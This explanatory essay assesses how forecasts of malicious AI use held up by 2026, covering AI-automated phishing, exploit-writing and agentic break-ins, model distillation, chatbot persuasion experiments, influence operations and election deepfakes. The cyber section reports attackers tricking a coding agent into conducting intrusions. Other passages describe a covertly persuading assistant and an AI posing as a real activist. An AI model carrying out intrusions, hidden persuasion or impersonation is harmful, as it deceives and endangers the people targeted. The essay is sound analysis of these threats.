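The list in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is closer to observed use because it covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It has seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and scams, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and the main victim in these cases is Anthropic itself.

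Scams have their own area in this list, but ordinary scams can still be left out. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, such as a network of fake dating apps, and warned that they were not typical. Scammers could use a chatbot to write thousands of messages posing as people's grandsons without any being unusual enough to include.

### What appeared, vanished or moved

The table compares the 2018 forecast with five later lists: those of Weidinger and colleagues (2021), Marchal and colleagues (2024), the EU code (2025), the international report (2026) and Anthropic (2026). "Yes" means that the harm is a category or a main part of one.

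| Harm | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, international | 2026, company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surveillance | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Biological or chemical weapons | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drones and other conventional weapons | Yes | In part | No | No | No | Yes |
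| Sexual images without consent | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attacking or copying AI models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the two main additions, biological weapons entered the legal lists because of what models might enable, while sexual images entered Marchal's list because reporters had found victims. The EU code's compilers selected risks for their potential scale, which may be why the code omits fraud and sexual images even though both are well documented. Fraud is also already a crime, and developers are not always best placed to stop it.

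Lists published after 2018 no longer treated physical attacks as a separate domain, probably because most of them covered models that produce text and images rather than machines that move. This change is not evidence that drones became less dangerous. Several lists also left out surveillance, but Anthropic's included it again when the company found people using its models for it. Copying a private model, one of the 2018 scenarios, later reappeared under the name "distillation".

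The most surprising change was the addition of loss of control. Brundage and colleagues had left accidents to other researchers, but five years later the American order made a model's ability to evade human control part of the definition of "dual-use". The Hugging Face break-in shows why misuse and loss of control are difficult to separate. Under the EU code, it would raise concerns about both cyberattacks and loss of control. In the international report's scheme, it would probably be a malfunction, and a list of malicious users would not include it.

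## Did the warnings about cyberattacks hold up?

Cyberattacks appear on all six lists compared above, and the evidence about them is unusually complete. By late 2026, investigators had seen real attackers do most of what the 2018 forecast's digital scenarios described. The table grades six predictions from that forecast by the three levels of evidence. The dates show roughly when evidence became public, so the misuse may have begun earlier.

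| Prediction | Plausible | Performs well | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing in bulk | Before 2018 | 2024 | October 2025 for writing messages, September 2026 for running a campaign |
| Finding software flaws | Before 2026 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Automated break-ins | November 2025 | April 2026, in simulations without defenders | November 2025 with some human direction, November 2026 with none |
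| Automated criminal chores | October 2025 | Not measured | October 2025 |
| Attacks that are harder to trace | September 2026 | Not measured | September 2026, in some cases |
| Copying private models | Early 2025 | September 2026, in part | Early 2025 |

### Tailored phishing

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let attackers research each target without having to send fewer messages. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* by sending phishing emails to 101 volunteers. For one group, an AI system looked up each person online and wrote the message without human help. In that group, 54 percent clicked on the link. The rate was also 54 percent for emails written by human experts, and 12 percent for ordinary mass phishing. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56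 percent.

With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and for experts could easily differ by 10 or 20 percentage points. But a fraudster doesn't need the AI to be quite as good as an expert, because each message costs so much less. In a 2025 trial with the news agency Reuters, Heiding sent scam emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 percent clicked. The trial included no human-written emails, so it shows that chatbot-written scams work on some older people, but not how they compare with scams written by people.

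Real attackers first used AI as a writing assistant. In October 2025 OpenAI described a group, apparently spying for China, that used ChatGPT to write polite emails, supposedly from academics and conference organisers, in Chinese, English and Japanese. The emails contained signs that they were fake, such as implausible contact details. The group also looked into using another company's model, DeepSeek, to pick targets and email them in bulk, but OpenAI could not confirm that the group had done so.

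By 2026 another group had automated most of this work. Anthropic found Russian-speaking spies using AI to build lists of targets, set up the phishing sites, send the emails and watch for people who fell for them. The humans stepped in mainly to refine the AI's instructions. This is very close to the 2018 scenario, except that the attackers wanted military and diplomatic secrets instead of money.

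### Finding and exploiting flaws

To break in through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at both that it gave access only to selected organisations. In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, confirmed a large advance in writing exploits but not in finding flaws.

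Epoch combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. The best scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equally good, partly because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

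There was no comparable test for finding flaws, so Epoch looked at what defenders had found. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

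The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of whether the model could carry out an attack from beginning to end. The main test was to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of the expert-level exercises that no model could solve before April 2025.

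The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

The institute has also had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, it estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

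No wave of attacks immediately followed the warnings. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some security specialists thought the public reaction was overblown. Early users found that people still had to direct such models and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The lack of an immediate wave of attacks was only weak reassurance, because few attackers had access to Mythos. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or its sister model, Fable, up to August 2026.

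Efforts to keep such abilities from attackers may not work for long. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean the agencies no longer believed they could limit these abilities to people with good intentions.

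Criminals were finding uses for other models anyway. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Well-known criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google found it and alerted the maker, which may have prevented the attack. Google's analysts inferred that AI was involved from the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity rating. The style is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw.

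Attackers have since used more zero-days. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's monthly count rose from an average of eight in 2025 to 11 earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. AI is a likely cause, but the count does not show who or what found each flaw, and August could have been an unusual month.

### What defenders gained

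The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had mostly good results. Epoch AI quotes Palo Alto Networks, a security company, as saying that the latest models did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new class of flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions two Google tools, Big Sleep, which looks for flaws, and CodeMender, which repairs them.

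A fix protects people only after they install it, however, and publishing it also alerts attackers to the flaw. Attackers with AI can now act on that information much faster, but they also make mistakes just as fast. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them. Defenders still had to spend time working out which ones worked.

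### The first automated break-ins

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had found no evidence that its models had given hackers novel offensive capabilities. The people whose accounts it had closed wanted to write malware or phishing emails a little faster, and OpenAI thought they could have found the same help in public sources.

A month later Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude Code, its programming agent, had done most of the hacking. The suspected state-sponsored attackers had connected it to ordinary security-testing tools and tricked it into working for them. They broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says the agent stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and needed people only at a few key moments. The best laboratory evidence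 came five months later, when a model first finished the British institute's simulated attack.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed source on what most attackers were doing. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's investigators summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. This gave 13,873 observations, with a median of 16 different methods per account.

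Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. In total, 574 (69 percent) developed tools, and nearly all of those wrote malware. About 65 percent tried to make their files or code harder to recognise. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Anthropic concluded that attackers used AI less once they were inside, but some may have then switched to another model or done the later work where Anthropic could not see it.

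Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of the apparent threat from the user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Attackers were also moving towards later stages of an attack. Searching for user accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9 percent more common, while phishing became 8.6 percent less common. The average score was 46.8, but accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4.

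Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The least skilled users used about 16 methods on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. The espionage campaign of November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 methods, no more than some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues thought it stood out because the attackers had built a system that let the agent carry out one stage after another by itself.

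The rise in risk is hard to interpret, and Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of it. The score also includes the model's contribution, so it could have risen only because Claude improved, even if similar people kept making similar requests. It measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack succeeded, so someone who wrote working malware and never used it could still score highly.

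The sample is also probably skewed towards people who used Claude heavily or hid their purpose badly, because Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to identify the methods used. Like any threat report, the study covers only people the company caught misusing its own models, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all cyberattacks involve AI.

### The cases of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic described several later operations, which it had chosen because they were notable. The attackers all had AI do much of their work, but otherwise had little in common.

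| Attackers | Targets | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Stole emails from drone suppliers and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Software companies, an airline and others | Stole over a terabyte from one company and demanded a ransom |
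| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Found previously unknown flaws in a major security product |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, many linked to European politics | Got into at least 14 and stole records of people's political opinions |

The activist's case is probably the most striking because it looks like the work of a team. The activist used an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, against at least four victims, then built a search engine from tens of millions of stolen or leaked records. It let anyone search by name for people connected to a political movement.

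People still chose most targets and decided how to profit from what they stole. Anthropic warns against treating automation as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Google's reports show how quickly automation advanced. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware that calls an AI model while it runs. The following February, Google still described attackers as only beginning to show interest in building agents. By September, it had investigated a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud account and, in under six hours, used AI agents to build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from others. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said people could now assume that all attackers used AI in some way (ITPro's *We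 can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). Defenders can reasonably work on that assumption, but nobody has measured how many attackers use AI.

In September, Google said it had not seen attackers use AI to find zero-days and exploit them in real targets without human help, CyberInsider reports. Ten weeks later, Google announced what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from start to finish. Investigators found stolen data and a system called "exploit_agent" on a server the attackers had left exposed. The system turned newly published security patches into attacks on websites that had not yet installed them. The victims seem to have been mainly French media, entertainment and education sites.

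The November case did not quite reach the limit Google had set in September, because the software makers had already found and fixed these flaws. People had also built the system and presumably chosen its targets. But the system did the part of the work that used to need the most skill without a human, and thousands of organisations are slow to install fixes.

Such systems are easy to obtain. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that several groups used free tools made for testing a company's own security. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and energy companies. For now these tools are noisy and leave traces that help defenders catch them, but Google expects them to become stealthier.

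### Did AI give attackers anything new?

OpenAI's finding of October 2025 seems to conflict with the cases of 2026, but that depends largely on what "novel" means. If it means a type of attack that defenders have never seen, Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion a year later. None of its September cases depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and flaws in outdated software.

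"Novel" can also mean something a particular attacker could not have done before. Some of the attacks were novel in that sense. The activist probably could not have attacked 42 organisations and written a search engine alone, and two undergraduates would rarely have had the time to look for flaws around the clock. Several attackers also used undocumented flaws, which they could not have copied from public sources.

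OpenAI had compared its models with public information. This is a sensible baseline for judging what a model can teach attackers, but a poor one for judging how much work it can do for them, because a manual cannot attack thirty companies in four days. OpenAI may well have been right about the accounts it examined, since their users mostly had ChatGPT write text and code. Its finding went out of date when attackers began using AI to carry out the attacks.

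This is close to what the 2018 report predicted would follow from cheaper attacks. Anthropic says that automation cut the cost of each attack in the cases it described but left the possible gains about the same.

### Criminal chores and harder attribution

Criminals automated a wider range of tasks than the payments and ransom conversations imagined in 2018. A Russian-speaking malware developer had ChatGPT generate passwords in bulk and automate job applications. The ShinyHunters affiliates used AI to test stolen credentials and sort them by value, and one of them ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. In another of their operations, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The network of fake dating apps, a consumer scam, was the closest match to a chatbot that talks to victims.

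Nobody has run a trial to measure how much time AI saves on these chores. The lack of a trial probably matters less here than it does for phishing, because the criminals keep using AI, which is some evidence that it helps.

The prediction that attacks would become harder to trace has come true only in part. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a government was behind an attack, but Anthropic no longer considers this reliable. Some attackers also stole API keys, the codes that let a program use an AI service through a particular account. Their activity then appeared to come from the key's owner, who also paid for it. The French-speaking activist worked this way for a month.

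Using a hosted model can also expose an attacker, because the provider keeps records. Anthropic traced the Chinese-speaking group to the city of Changsha, and learned what two members were studying and that one was looking for a job in offensive hacking. Google had much less information about exploit_agent. It inferred from comments in the code that the operators spoke Russian, and named no group or state. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no provider records, so attribution may get harder as those models improve.

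### Copying private models

The nearest real equivalent to the model copying imagined in 2018 is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to rivals doing it covertly with Claude's answers, and in September 2026 it accused seven Chinese companies of this. Its figures for five of them follow.

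| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they exaggerate some of the gaps. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day if its campaign lasted the full three months. At its peak, it reached nearly 3 million a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The other two companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models.

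Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and returned Claude's answers as their own. One of those customers was working with data from a Russian defence agency, and the requests exposed working passwords for a government database.

These figures come from Anthropic, whose model was copied and which competes with the accused companies. They show the number of exchanges, not how much the rival models improved. Distillation passes on only some of a model's abilities and does not reveal its weights, so the 2018 prediction about reconstructing models has only partly come true. Still, in its own experiments, Anthropic found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

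Attackers have also tried to reach private models more directly. A Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen data from hotel booking companies attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

Copying a model could make other misuse easier, because the model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. According to Anthropic, distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the exchanges used for it contain little about hacking or biology. Zhipu deliberately tried to copy hacking ability. It started with Fable, but that model's safeguards led it to switch to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its staff thought less well protected. Zhipu publishes the weights of models such as GLM-5.2, so any hacking skill it copies may reach anyone who downloads a later version.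 Those users could include defenders such as Hugging Face's staff, who used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

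## Did the warnings about political manipulation and surveillance hold up?

The effects of propaganda are harder to establish than those of a cyberattack, because the publication of a fake news story doesn't show that it influenced anyone. AI propaganda does what people feared only if its messages are persuasive, propagandists use them, many people see them, and enough of those people change their beliefs or votes. Warnings about AI and democracy often combined these steps into one prediction. By late 2026, experiments had confirmed that AI can persuade, and threat reports had confirmed that propagandists use it. But few of the known campaigns had reached a large audience, and there was little sign that any had changed an election result. The warnings about surveillance, which doesn't depend on reaching an audience, have held up better.

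### Persuasion in experiments

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. They discuss two sets of experiments in which chatbots had a larger effect.

In one experiment, Hause Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each person then chatted with an AI model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. Three rounds of messages moved people 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The think tank AEI notes in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements that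 researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. Lin and colleagues got similar results before elections in Canada and Poland. The shifts reached 10 points or more on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

A shift in preference doesn't always change a vote. Somebody who moves from 20 to 24 on the scale will probably still vote the same way, so only people near the middle are likely to switch sides. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. That may have made them more resistant. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that short warnings cut the persuasive effect of AI by 48 percent. A chatbot that hid its purpose might therefore be more persuasive in any one conversation.

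The other set of experiments was much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. More than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

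Many people had feared microtargeting, in which a campaign uses personal data to tailor its messages, and the 2018 forecast included a scenario of false messages tailored to voters in swing districts. In these experiments, giving the models information about the participant added less than half a percentage point to the average shift. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence raised it from 8.3 to 10.6 points. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points.

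Training a system specifically to persuade also made it more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need a leading model, although the method required more than 56,000 recorded conversations. Vargiu and Nai report that with every technique combined, the estimated shift was 16 points, and 26 among people who had disagreed at first. But the techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

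By 2026 AI could persuade people better than experts could, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, but AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Some of the debaters then trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but were still less persuasive than the AI.

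The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write and how quickly. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. These experiments all took place in text, where fast writing is a big advantage, so they don't show that AI would beat a canvasser in person.

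Models from different companies have also proved persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four leading models in a survey of 6,157 people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (0.187, standard error 0.051) and Grok 4 the smallest (0.118, standard error 0.030), but the difference could be due to chance.

### Persuasion in everyday use

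These studies all recruited people to talk with a persuasive chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. The first kept the ordinary assistant. The second had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive chat.

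Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open chat moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open chat would have shifted it by 21 points.

One reason for the small effect was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page for everyone. Even then, 40 percent of the group never saw it. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who got at least one argument from the intended side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those whom the arguments actually reached was roughly:

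0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only about a fifth of 0.36. The rarity of the arguments therefore halved the effect, and their weakness accounts for the rest of the reduction. A remark about basic income in a conversation about household budgets is much less persuasive than a discussion of the policy itself. In the stealth conversations that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

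The stealth group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. However, the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, and a company could also train its model to persuade. The experiment tested only the threat of a company secretly steering its own chatbot. A propagandist with fake accounts can choose whom to approach and what to talk about, but has to get strangers to answer.

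### What propagandists do with AI

Goldstein and colleagues published the most detailed forecast of AI propaganda in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. They drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts and considered only text. They were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations but unsure exactly how. They expected seven changes in who runs campaigns, how campaigns operate and what they publish. Most of the evidence in the table comes from the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report.

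| | Forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Governments, companies, exiles and lone operators all used AI; nobody knows whether there are more of them |
| Actors | Firms for hire become more important | A French advertising agency and a Turkish technology company ran campaigns or sold the means to run them |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow in scale | One network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages |
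| Behaviour | Existing tactics become cheaper | Staff supplying Russian state media used AI as a sub-editor |
| Behaviour | New tactics appear, such as one-to-one chatbots | An AI agent posed as a real activist in live conversations |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | True in experiments; unproven in real campaigns |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Mixed |

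The forecasts about behaviour were the most accurate. The predicted one-to-one chatbot appeared in an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the writing style, then used it to discuss politics with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved.

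Goldstein and colleagues expected campaigns to become harder to discover because investigators had often caught them by finding the same text in many places, and a language model can word every post differently. Propagandists did tell Claude to remove signs of machine writing. But duplicate text still exposed the network with 8,913 articles that Anthropic traced to the French agency. Its websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Detected campaigns like this one are weak evidence against the forecast, though, because other campaigns may have become harder to find.

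OpenAI's reports show the same steady adoption. In May 2024, it described five covert influence operations that had used its models and said none had gained much reach. By October, it had stopped more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, according to OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). The two counts aren't comparable because the later one wasn't limited to influence operations.

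A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how little a provider can do alone. ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later had it edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. They also described staff forging documents and posing as American officials to intimidate people. If this description is accurate, AI was one tool in a large bureaucracy that still relied on people.

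### How far the campaigns reached

Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Of the eight operations it rated in 2026, one was in Category One, three were in Category Two, three were in Category Three, and only one reached Category Four.

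In a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had founded. Local news outlets then repeated some of it. Claude also produced employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and helped score the station's journalists. The operation found an audience because it had a radio station, and it would have had the station without AI.

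OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about social media. In one operation, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to have mattered more than the text.

Anthropic often catches operations while the operators are still preparing them, so some of these campaigns might otherwise have grown. The number of people reached is also a poor measure of a campaign aimed at a few powerful people. Anthropic linked one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, who wanted to discredit the Muslim Brotherhood and deflect criticism of their country's conduct in Sudan's war. Its operator used Claude to write testimony for two speakers at the United Nations Human Rights Council and to profile members of the European Parliament. Influencing a few diplomats could matter more than getting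 a million views, though Anthropic could not confirm that the material had any effect.

### Deepfakes and elections

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* tested the widespread expectation that deepfakes would be prominent in the 2024 elections, when much of the world voted. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan took every case in *WIRED*'s database of AI-made political content from that year's elections, identified its purpose, and estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI. They found that half of the uses were not deceptive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to reproduce without AI, results that Schneier quotes in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, who followed the British, French and European elections that year, found few fakes that spread widely and no evidence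 that they had changed a result.

The best-known American case was the fake call in President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for a dollar, and that the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. The case stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about relief after two hurricanes, spread without much help from AI. Deepfakes seemed to harden the opinions people already had of candidates they disliked, which differs from the 2018 scenario, where viewers believe a fake video of a leader is real.

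A database of known cases cannot include private messages or fakes that nobody recognised. But a deepfake that swung a national election would have needed a large audience, so it would have been hard to miss.

Propagandists have kept trying to use AI for political manipulation. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude while spreading invented claims about the country's president. One post that Anthropic matched to the editor's work had about 2,000 views. In Malaysia, a commercial platform built with Claude used census data and millions of voter records to sort people in all 222 constituencies by race, religion and attitude to royalty. The platform managed more than 1,000 fake accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that real communities had picked up its material. One request was for a million artificial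 views on the prime minister's account, which would have made him look popular without directly persuading anyone.

The clearest figures for the US midterm elections of November 2026 concern chatbots rather than deepfakes. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September. About one in 200 concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote. Even at that low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would get 10,000 requests for voting advice each week, possibly from undecided voters.

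### Were the fears overblown?

Before most of this evidence existed, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that misinformation was already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very little of it. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrusted institutions consumed most of it and could already find as much as they wanted. AI could increase the supply, they argued, but not the demand or the time people have to read.

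They gave similar answers to the fear that AI would produce better fakes. Photoshop had made convincing fakes possible for decades, and most people got their news from a few mainstream outlets, where they would never see such fakes. AI could also help honest journalists. People saw far more reliable news than misinformation, so to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news. The main cost of personalised propaganda was in reaching people, and AI did little to reduce it.

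Much of this has held up well. Hardly anyone read the French agency's thousands of articles, and personalisation added little in the experiments. Simon and Altay later made the same argument about elections in *Generative AI and elections*. The 2023 article was less accurate about persuasion itself. It predicted that political messages would continue to have small effects because persuasion is difficult, but a conversation with a chatbot turned out to be much more effective than an advertisement.

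Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media. A radio listener in Bangui has fewer other sources to compare with what they hear. In a footnote, they set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might pose as humans, form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. The imitation of the Iranian activist three years later came close to this, though on a small scale.

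Other researchers doubt that cost and distribution are the main limits. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, because they worried about lawsuits and their reputations. If so, the shortage of deceptive deepfakes in 2024 was partly due to law and custom, and could end if people stopped expecting any penalty.

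Small measured effects don't rule out slow damage to trust. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon still thinks AI is unlikely to swing elections soon. He worries more that governments, parties and news organisations will use it carelessly and that people will trust them less. If voters believe AI rigged an election, their trust may fall even if it didn't. Exaggerated warnings could contribute to this, as the 2023 article had pointed out. An eight-week experiment would miss a decline that took ten years. Trust was also already low or falling in many countries, so it would be hard to tell how much of any further fall was due to AI.

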